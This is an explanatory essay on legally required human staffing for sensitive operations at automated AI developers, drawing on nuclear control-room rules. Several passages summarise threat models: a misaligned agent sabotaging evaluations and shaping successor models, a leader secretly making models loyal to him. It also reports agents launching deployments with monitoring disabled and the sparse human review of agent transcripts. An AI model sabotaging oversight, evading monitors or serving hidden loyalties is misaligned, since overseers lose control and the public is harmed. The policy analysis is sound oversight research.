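# Minimum human staffing rules for sensitive operations at highly automated AI developers

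## What a staffing mandate is and why automated AI developers raise the question

A staffing mandate is a binding rule that a minimum number of qualified humans fill named posts or take part in named operations. Nuclear control rooms, airliner cockpits, merchant ships and some hospital wards have long had such rules, mostly without controversy. The proposal to apply one to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is much newer. People are raising it because AI systems now do a large part of those companies' research and engineering. A law could require that people still take part when a company trains a model, gives anyone access to its inner workings or decides to deploy it.

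A mandate can take three forms. It can require that somebody always hold a post, so that, for example, no training run continues unless a qualified operator is on duty. It can require a human signature on certain decisions. A decision that only a human may authorize under the rules is called a reserved decision, or in some sources a "non-delegable decision". Or it can fix a ratio of people to work, as some hospital rules do by capping the number of patients per nurse.

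None of these guarantees much by itself. The operator on duty may have a screen that shows nothing useful, or may lack stop authority, the recognized power of a person in a post to halt an operation without first asking a superior. The signatory may be a rubber stamp, someone who approves nearly everything and adds no independent judgment. A rubber stamp has formal authority, the right to decide, but whoever or whatever prepared the proposal has real authority, which is actual control over the outcome. A ratio needs a unit of work to count, and that unit is hard to choose when a company can split the same job among ten AI systems or ten thousand.

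### The operations in question

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers to improve the model's performance on its training material. Developers usually start with pre-training on an enormous body of text, then move to post-training, where further examples and reward signals shape how the model behaves. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run or alter the model and try to remove its safeguards.

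Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before outsiders can use it through an app, a paid API or downloaded weights. Companies normally use their strongest model internally first, and much of that use goes toward building the next model.

Most automation at AI developers runs through AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work with little or no human input at each step. Given a research task, an agent may write the code, launch an experiment, read the results and launch another before anyone looks at the work.

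### How far the automation has gone

Nearly all the public numbers come from the companies. The fullest collection is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development (R&D) to agents inside the company, and divides this into doing the work, reviewing the work and making the decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The main figures follow.

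| Measure | Value | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | over 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | about 30,000 (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Interactive agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic | 6 (August 2026) | Wilmers and colleagues, for Anthropic |
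| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organization | 5.7 (November 2026) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's internal coding-agent sessions that its monitors escalate for review | 0.001–0.01% | Pistillo and colleagues, from OpenAI's account of March 2026 |
| Anthropic's agent transcripts that human safety reviewers read | about 0.0001% or less | Pistillo and colleagues, from Anthropic's figures of 2026 |

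The 26% is the share of work that Anthropic rates as "AI leads", the second-highest of six levels running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while humans supervise, correct the course and approve the output. More than 90% of the work is at or above the next level down, where agents do large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the R&D it measured. The 26% therefore covers research that people still supervise, but it doesn't measure how much they supervise. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, agents could also already lead every task in one line of research while the company-wide share still looks modest.

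Code volume should be treated with even more caution. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and that the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agrees that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But he concludes that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagree. His note discloses that Claude checked the mathematics and no second human did, a small example of the practice a staffing mandate would address.

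The one substantial outside check comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Employees with access to the strongest internal model, which the public did not have, estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat self-reported productivity as a measure of research progress.

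METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, according to the passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

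Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week. Anthropic says this is one or two in every thousand, so the total is between 50 and 100 million a week. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and only dedicated safety review, so they exclude an engineer's review of her own agent's code before merging it. The Apollo paper's summary presents the result as the share of agent activity that humans review at all, which the underlying data do not support. The numbers do show that almost nobody outside the team that launched an agent looks at what it did, and that other AI systems choose and summarize the few transcripts that people see.

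People could not read much more of what AI agents write. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. In an extreme case, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics that the company says it has resolved. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text those agents generated. Any mandate that fixes a ratio of readers to agent output would have to deal with volumes like these from the start.

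### Why the remaining human steps are under pressure

According to Pistillo and colleagues, humans at the leading companies still set the broad research directions, and senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the large go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a costly pre-training run, deploy a model or loosen the oversight of agents. The paper's summary has a more alarming tone and presents the 26% figure as a sign that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The detailed discussion is the better guide, because the definition of work that AI "leads" includes human approval of the outputs.

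The worry is that a company gains more speed from each human step it removes than from the one before, and the most from the last few. A process with several stages can run only as fast as its slow stages allow, as the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out about processors in 1967. If people's work takes up a share *h* of the original time and machines do the rest instantly, the whole process can speed up by at most 1/*h*. The limit is a fivefold speedup if people's work takes up a fifth of the time, and tenfold if it takes up a tenth.

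Anthropic's workforce study suggests that this pressure already exists. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that waiting for human input makes up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Taken at face value, this means a session that never waited would finish five times as fast. Elapsed time is a crude measure, since it presumably counts a session left open during its owner's meeting as waiting. The incentive to reduce waiting is still real, and a company that gives up the extra speed on its own may fall behind a rival that does not, which is the basic case for a binding rule over a voluntary one.

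Pistillo and colleagues say that the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, which reads a little too much into the companies' plans. OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028, for instance, is an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment. A company could have such a system and still keep people in charge of what it trains and releases, but it is unclear whether it would do so without a legal duty.

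### Three purposes

The most ordinary purpose of a staffing mandate is to catch errors. If an agent misreads a result or leaves a bug in a safety test, a competent person can notice before the mistake gets into a product. That person needs skill and time, and has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anthropic has warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". AI monitors already do most of this checking, and could be faster and perhaps better at it than a person, but they may share the blind spots of the agents they check. A person who is worse on average may therefore still catch errors that the agents and monitors all miss. Seeded tests, in which someone plants known flaws among real cases and counts how many the reviewers find, could settle the question, but no company has published such a test of its human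 reviewers.

A second purpose is to stop a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent in a trusted position inside the company could tamper with the next model's training so that it shares the agent's aims, and sabotage the evaluations that would have exposed the problem. The company would then put that successor to work on the model after it, and each generation would be more capable than the last. The paper presents this cycle as a threat model and does not claim that it has occurred. Parts of it have some support. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from one that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, and OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

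Guarding against a misaligned agent differs from catching errors. Errors can occur almost anywhere, but a misaligned agent would act where nobody looks and would write its proposals to win approval. A reviewer who sees only summaries written by other AI systems would have trouble noticing. She needs a source of information that the agents do not control and the authority to stop them herself, since an agent can do a great deal while a request travels up the hierarchy.

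The third purpose is to stop misuse by the company's own leaders. The argument for it rests on the ability of staff to refuse, and has little to do with how well they review work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators have always relied on other people. They need soldiers, civil servants and workers, all of whom can refuse. This need for cooperation spreads power through a society, though nobody designed it to. If a leader can replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, he no longer needs their cooperation, and their resignations, strikes and leaks stop constraining him.

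In one of the cases, an AI company's management builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. Later, the chief executive can tell the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models then pass the loyalty on to their successors. No other human needs to know. With human engineers, the same order would have required many people to stay silent, and any of them might have objected, as employees of AI companies have sometimes done.

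The paper's argument depends on AI systems far more capable than those that existed when it was written, ones that surpass top human experts in fields such as cyber offence and strategic planning. The paper also acknowledges that AI systems would not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and says that there would be pressure to make them obey the law. The measures in its summary include audits for secret loyalties and information security that holds even against senior executives, but not a minimum number of human staff. Inferring a staffing mandate from the argument is plausible, but the inference has a gap. Leaders in the past were constrained because they needed the cooperation of thousands of people, not all of whom they could choose. A rule that keeps four people in the building restores very little of that constraint if the chief executive chooses them.

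So a rule may serve one purpose and fail at another. Requiring the chief executive to approve every large training run might catch a mistake if the executive reads the file, but it does not guard against misconduct by the chief executive. A two-person rule, which requires two authorized people for an action, makes it harder for a single insider to copy the weights, but two tired reviewers may miss the same bug. An operator with stop authority can shut down a rogue agent overnight, but may see no reason to intervene when an agent is following instructions from the company's leaders.

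## What law and company policy now reserve for humans

European law already contains a two-person rule for AI, but it applies to the use of finished systems. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14(5) also bars an organization from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it.

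The provision contains much of what a staffing mandate would need: a number of people, a qualification they must have, and a specific step that cannot happen without them. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, since agencies that do this work are presumably among the main users of the systems it covers.

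Article 14(5)'s two-person requirement does not cover how the system is built. A company could in principle have AI agents build a face-recognition product without human engineers, and its customers would still comply as long as two trained people checked each match. Adapting the rule for developers would be difficult because a training run, unlike a match, is not a single event with a yes-or-no answer. It lasts for weeks, and someone would first have to decide which moments in it count as decisions.

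Even for users, the second-checker rule will not take effect before December 2027. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

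### Laws and bills aimed at developers

Laws written for frontier AI developers mostly require them to provide information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to explain, in frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and safety protocols, how they handle severe risks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to share similar reports with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. In September 2026 California added SB 813, which concerns independent verification organizations, outside bodies meant to check developers' claims.

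President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its written terms go further, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

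| Instrument | Status in November 2026 | Main demand on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Disclosure |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | Disclosure |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed September 2026 | Outside verification |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Disclosure to the AI Office |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |
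| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Bill, July 2026 | Disclosure, outside verification, emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Bill, July 2026 | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Rep. Whitesides's bill (US House) | Bill, August 2026 | Monitoring of self-improving AI systems |

The clearest human decision in the table belongs to a cabinet Secretary. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a Secretary intervene when a situation is grave enough, so someone outside the company could order a halt after something had gone wrong. This is quite different from requiring someone inside the company to give approval beforehand, but an emergency order still needs someone at the company who knows which systems to switch off and can do it. Pistillo and colleagues make a related point about containment plans, which may fail if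 their drafters do not realize that agents run whole lines of research and that a problem can spread without any employee noticing. A kill-switch law would work better with a staffing mandate, even if its sponsors did not have one in mind.

Outside auditors add human review, but they usually look at evidence the company has chosen to give them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent example. It involved heavy redactions, and METR's planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the project. Pistillo and colleagues take this as a sign that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run, which seems right. A statutory right to the data would strengthen an auditor's position, but an auditor who reports after the fact still does not approve anything. An auditor who had to sign off before the company could proceed would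 be closer to a required human.

### Whether "deployment" includes use inside the company

If a legal duty begins when a company "deploys" a model, and deployment means public release, the company can use its strongest system internally for months before the duty applies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union to see how broadly "deployment" could be interpreted. In most of them, it could cover more than public or commercial release, and a few definitions explicitly included internal use.

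This is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate internal deployment without a new statute. But it depends on what lawyers could argue "under specific interpretations", and a company with a lot at stake would argue the opposite. The review dates from April 2025, before the governors signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Even a generous reading of "deploy" would cover only one of the operations that matter here, because starting a training run is not deployment on any natural reading, and neither is giving an engineer or an agent a copy of the weights.

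Stix and colleagues thought internal deployment appeared to have no governance at all. They proposed that each company create an oversight board and a dedicated team to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce limits on who may use which system. This comes fairly close to a staffing requirement, since both bodies would need people to serve on them. But Stix and colleagues addressed the proposal to the companies and left open whether law should require it.

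California may be the first to ask AI developers how much human involvement remains. On November 16, 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency sent the governor a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it recommends requiring companies to report their automation levels, much as Anthropic now does voluntarily. Two days later, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. A reporting duty would not require companies to keep any humans involved, but a legislature would need this kind of information, standardized across companies, before setting a minimum staffing level.

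### Who approves at Anthropic and OpenAI

Company policy is more specific than the law about who decides. Anthropic's governing document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy puts a designated Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. Pistillo and colleagues count this officer among the senior people who still make the large go/no-go decisions.

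The policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains what dangers its models pose and why it thinks it can go on developing and deploying them. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the approval rules in version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite of the policy. Under these rules, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints part of the board, must both approve a report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on an argument about marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a company adds to what its competitors are already creating, and a company can use it to justify a model that would look too dangerous on its own, on the grounds that rivals will release something similar anyway.

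This decision really is reserved for humans, and it is a sensible one to reserve, since a company under pressure will always find "others are doing it too" an attractive argument. But the board approves only a report, which may cover several models, and someone lower down still has to approve each training run. Independent third-party review is required only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and if Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted".

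*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, offers a harsher reading. It argues that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each release and then judges that argument itself. People who badly want to release a model will usually be able to persuade themselves, so on this view the policy contains almost no meaningful commitment about releases. This is somewhat overstated, because having to publish the reasoning is a constraint, and a board that must sign its name to a marginal-risk argument may ask harder questions than the team that wrote it. But the critique is right that a required human approval adds little when the approvers also set the standard and nobody outside can overrule them.

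Anthropic can also change the standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and the policy had reached version 3.4 a little over three months later. Most revisions of a policy like this are probably harmless, and some will be improvements. But the February rewrite dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No regulator had to agree to that change. Anthropic notes that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but even if a statute obliged the company to follow its published policy, the company would still write that policy.

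OpenAI's arrangements are less clear. Pistillo and colleagues say that people still make the consequential decisions there, citing a company statement on safety and security practices from September 2024. That statement is two years old and may be out of date, given how quickly OpenAI is automating its research. A more recent procedure gives named humans something like stop authority over agents. When OpenAI's monitors flag an agent's activity, the reviewer must either establish quickly that it is a false alarm or pause the activity within 30 minutes. As with Anthropic, the company set this rule itself. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear which decisions any of the companies would reserve for humans no matter how capable the agents became.

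### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 produced a more formal account of who holds power there. Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file a registration statement, the S-1, which describes its business, its governance and the risks to investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma of Fortune (2026) finds the filing useful because it shows who can pause a release. He advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

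*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third, and that it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A person who delays a major model there also delays the revenue that is supposed to pay for this spending.

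The main structural protection is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, an NPR report carried by HeadTopics. Dissolving the trust takes the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholder votes, so any one co-founder can block it. If the founders are united, they need only enough shareholder support to reach that majority. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a dispute over holding back an advanced model for a few months of extra tests, in which the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their power. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule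 the trust, and adds that it looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body.

Those employees have a lot to lose from a delay. The NPR report puts their combined holdings at about $232 billion for a staff of 5,300, an average of roughly $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven. Wealth on that scale may make some people braver, because they no longer need the job, but an employee who blocks a release may also be reducing her own fortune and her colleagues'.

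Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a social mission against shareholders' interests. Experts who spoke to Boston 25 News for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought this gave Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Directors can accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the legal form does not specify which decisions a human must make.

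In its amended filing of November 2, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, meeting this threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy would trigger extra safety rules. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying in the same filing that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its AI research.

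Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in an S-1, so companies word these filings carefully. Anthropic is therefore probably considering such a rule. The same caution explains why the sentence commits the company to so little. It does not identify the decisions, and Anthropic could consider a requirement and then reject it without breaking a promise. Still, a leading developer has told investors that it may have to formally require human approval, when until recently it could assume that people would make the decisions.

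### A number, a qualification and protection for refusal

If Anthropic adopted the rule and published a good list of reserved decisions, it would still have to say how many people must approve them. One executive clearing hundreds of requests between meetings would technically satisfy a requirement for "human approval". Lawmakers are not close to settling this for the companies. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed frameworks largely stop short of requiring specific disclosures about how much work, review and decision-making agents have taken over, so those frameworks are unlikely to set a minimum number of people.

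The approvers would also need a qualification. Article 14(5) requires competence, training and authority of people who confirm a face match, a much easier task than judging whether a proposed change to an agent's oversight is safe. The developers have made little progress on equivalent standards for their own reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for them as future work, and Anthropic says that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step. A law could require a certificate or a number of years' experience, but nobody can yet say with much confidence which credential predicts that a person will catch a dangerous proposal.

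Protection for the person who refuses may be the hardest part to improvise. Pausing an agent at OpenAI after a monitor has flagged it is a routine part of a reviewer's job, unlike telling the chief executive that a finished model cannot be released this quarter. A rule that requires a signature does not by itself stop the company from replacing the person who must sign. Ordinary employment and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or refuse to break the law. Releasing a model too early may be legal, so those laws might not protect an approver who blocks a release on her own judgment.

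## How nuclear plants moved from a fixed number of operators to an approved staffing plan

Since 1983, US nuclear regulators have set a minimum number of operators for each shift and the qualifications those operators need. Much of their later work on staffing deals with when a company that has automated more of the work may use fewer people. The same question would soon arise under any staffing mandate for AI developers.

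### The 1983 minimum

Before 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required only one licensed person at the controls of a running reactor and a senior operator who could be at the plant or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The crew misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The crew received much of the blame, but NRC staff and the industry also concluded that shift crews had to get better at recognizing and diagnosing problems.

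The first remedy was to require every plant, from January 1, 1980, to have one extra person on duty, called a shift technical advisor. This engineer advised the shift supervisor in an emergency but did not operate the controls. The NRC meant the post to be temporary, until operators had better training. Four decades later every US plant still had an advisor, as the reactor safety expert Dennis Bley noted in *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, although at some plants a senior operator also filled the role.

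The lasting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), dates from July 1983. It sets a minimum crew for every shift, made up of operators, who may work the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other operators. The crew's size depends on how many reactors a site has, how many are running and how many control rooms they use. The main rows below come from the NRC's 2005 manual *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791). An entry of "2 + 3" means two senior operators and three operators.

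| Reactors running | One-reactor site | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, three control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 4 + 6 |

A site with a single running reactor therefore needs four licensed people. The NRC considers these numbers to include a safety margin, with enough people to run the plant "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them".

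The rule also specifies where operators must be. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and each fueled reactor needs a licensed person at its controls. While workers load fuel or otherwise alter the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties.

A head count can miss a breach of these requirements. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a plant where both reactor operators on shift left the control room while the reactor was at power. A senior operator and three trainees kept watching the plant, but only the senior operator had a license. One trainee realized that nobody licensed was directly supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back. An AI company could break a staffing rule in a similar way if it had enough people in the room but too few who were qualified to act.

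### Licenses and working hours

Each person in the table needs an individual NRC license under Part 55 of the same regulations. The regulations allow the holder of a senior operator's license both to work the controls and to direct other licensed operators.

Operator license candidates take a written examination and an operating test. According to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, the company behind a new type of plant must analyze the tasks its crew will perform in normal operation and in emergencies, then list the knowledge and abilities those tasks require. The examination covers a sample of that list, so examiners can trace a question to a task the crew performs. A credential for people who approve AI agents' proposals could start from the same kind of analysis.

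Part 26 limits operators' working hours. A plant can sometimes waive a limit, but only if a supervisor assesses the operator within the four hours before the extra work begins and finds that he is not fatigued. If he is likely to become fatigued during the extra hours, the plant must refuse the waiver or set conditions on his work, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*. Without such limits, a plant could satisfy the 1983 table with four exhausted people, and an AI company could meet a staffing minimum by keeping its daytime reviewers awake to cover the night.

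### How a plant can ask for a smaller crew

The 1983 table covers plants with at most three reactors, no more than two of them run from any one control room, and lists only two kinds of job. By the early 2000s, engineers were designing plants that would not fit the table, including some that could cool themselves without pumps. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2004) drew on research at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and concluded that crew size at such plants should be based on the plant's design and tests of crew performance rather than a prescribed number.

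NUREG-1791 turned this idea into an 11-step review. The NRC's reviewers first establish which requirement the company wants to be exempt from, what people will do at the plant and which conditions would be hardest for them. They look at experience from similar plants. The company then has to show which functions it gives to people and which to machines, break the human functions down into tasks, group the tasks into jobs and work out how many people those jobs require. Near the end, the company tests whether the proposed crew can perform under demanding conditions. The NRC calls this step, validation, the most important. Finally, the reviewers decide whether the public would be about as safe as under the standard rule.

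The burden of proof therefore falls on the company that wants fewer people. Until it has persuaded the NRC, the table applies.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors share one control room. The 1983 rule would have required as many as 12 operators at the controls. In 2015 NuScale proposed a crew of six for the whole plant, and the NRC found this acceptable after simulator tests. The company then asked for a crew of three, with two senior operators, one operator and no shift technical advisor. NuScale (2021) published the NRC's evaluation of this request with the approved plan. The evaluation shows in unusual detail how a regulator can check a staffing number.

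NuScale put crews in a simulator of the 12-module control room and ran three scenarios designed to overload them. In one, a module suffered core damage that the crew could not prevent, which was meant to put them under stress. Another combined a severe accident in one module with problems in a second. The third affected every module at once and required a long series of manual shutdown steps. NuScale also made some of the automation fail.

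The operators had 30 hours of simulator training, but it covered only three of the 20 events in the test. They completed every time-limited task on time. They left one task unfinished, an administrative one with no deadline, to deal with a more urgent problem. On a NASA questionnaire that rates workload from 0 to 100, average scores ranged from 10 to 28 depending on the position. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration during the scenario with unavoidable core damage. Scores for awareness of the plant's condition averaged 97%.

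This was a small experiment, with two crews and three scenarios, run by NuScale, which wanted the smaller crew. All three operators were in the control room when each scenario began, although NuScale's plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on site. NRC staff checked the results by watching recordings of the trials, comparing the training with the test, and sending NuScale 15 written questions, including one about the operator who might be elsewhere. NuScale answered that two people could begin the response and that the third would have ample time to return.

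That answer is convincing mainly because of the reactor's design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisory body, wrote in its letter *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that operators do not have to intervene for 72 hours in the accidents the plant is built to withstand. For rarer and more severe accidents, the safety analysis relied on only two human actions, both of which one person could complete from the control room. NuScale argued persuasively that more operators would not make either action more likely to succeed.

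The approval depends on these features, so if a later version of the reactor required more from its operators, a plant could not rely on the three-person plan without further evaluation. The plan also allows the crew to fall below the minimum for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, provided that the plant acts immediately to fill the gap. A minimum for AI developers would need a similar allowance, because otherwise a single sick reviewer could halt a training run.

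The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the plan but called it a major departure that could set a "strong precedent". It recommended adding independent engineering expertise during the first startup and until operators had experience with several modules. It also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer interface, and wanted drills in which the interface failed in partial and confusing ways. NRC staff had seen a related problem in the original six-person design. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* explains that automation kept the workload manageable across 12 reactors but could also introduce new kinds of error.

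Bley, a member of the committee, agreed that NuScale could do without a separate advisor but did not want other plants to assume that they could too. His main evidence was another experiment at Halden, which placed the advisor at the senior operator's desk, at an adjacent desk or in a separate room with its own displays. The researchers observed groupthink when the advisor sat at either desk, but not when the advisor was in the separate room. Crews preferred to have the advisor with them, where the senior operator often had him help with the crew's work. NRC staff gave the result little weight because the groupthink had caused no harm in the experiment. Bley called the lack of harm luck. He compared the staff's reasoning to that of the managers who, before the Challenger exploded, took partly eroded seals on earlier space shuttle flights as proof of a safety margin.

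He also gives a reason to be cautious about simulator tests in general. During a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant, operators failed to recognize that the reactor was cooling too fast. They said their simulator training on a similar-looking event had misled them.

The Halden result can help AI companies design reviewer posts. A required reviewer there would probably sit with the team whose work she reviews and share its deadlines. Moving her to another part of the company, with her own access to the logs, might help more than giving her a colleague at the next desk.

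### Part 53: the company proposes, the regulator approves

Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for commercial reactors of any design, was in the federal regulations by 2026. A company that applies under it proposes its own minimum crew, so it no longer needs an exemption from the 1983 table. The NRC explains that the old numbers could require too many operators for a new design, or too few. Plants licensed under the older rules must still follow the table unless they hold an exemption.

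The procedure is in section 53.730 of the eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. The applicant starts with the functions that keep the plant safe, such as cooling the fuel, and explains how the plant will perform them. The applicant then assigns them to human action, automation or physical features. These features can be active, like a pump; passive, like water that flows down by gravity; or inherent, like fuel that reacts more slowly as it heats up.

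The staffing plan follows from these assignments. If safety depends on operators, the applicant must state how many it will have in each mode of operation, along with their positions and qualifications, and support the plan with an analysis of the work. The NRC's reviewers also look for jobs with conflicting duties. For instance, a senior operator who has to work the controls may lose track of the overall state of the plant.

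The crew must also be able to reach an engineer when something happens that no procedure or training covers. This requirement replaces the one for a shift technical advisor. The engineer needs a relevant degree or a professional license, but may be off site if she can see the same displays as the crew or similar data. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to ten minutes. She advises the crew but can't give orders or operate equipment unless she also holds an operating post.

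Finally, the NRC approves the plan as part of the plant's license. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the company must then maintain the approved crew until it has permanently closed the plant and removed the fuel. The company proposed the number, but approval makes it a legal duty, so the company can't quietly abandon it in a bad year.

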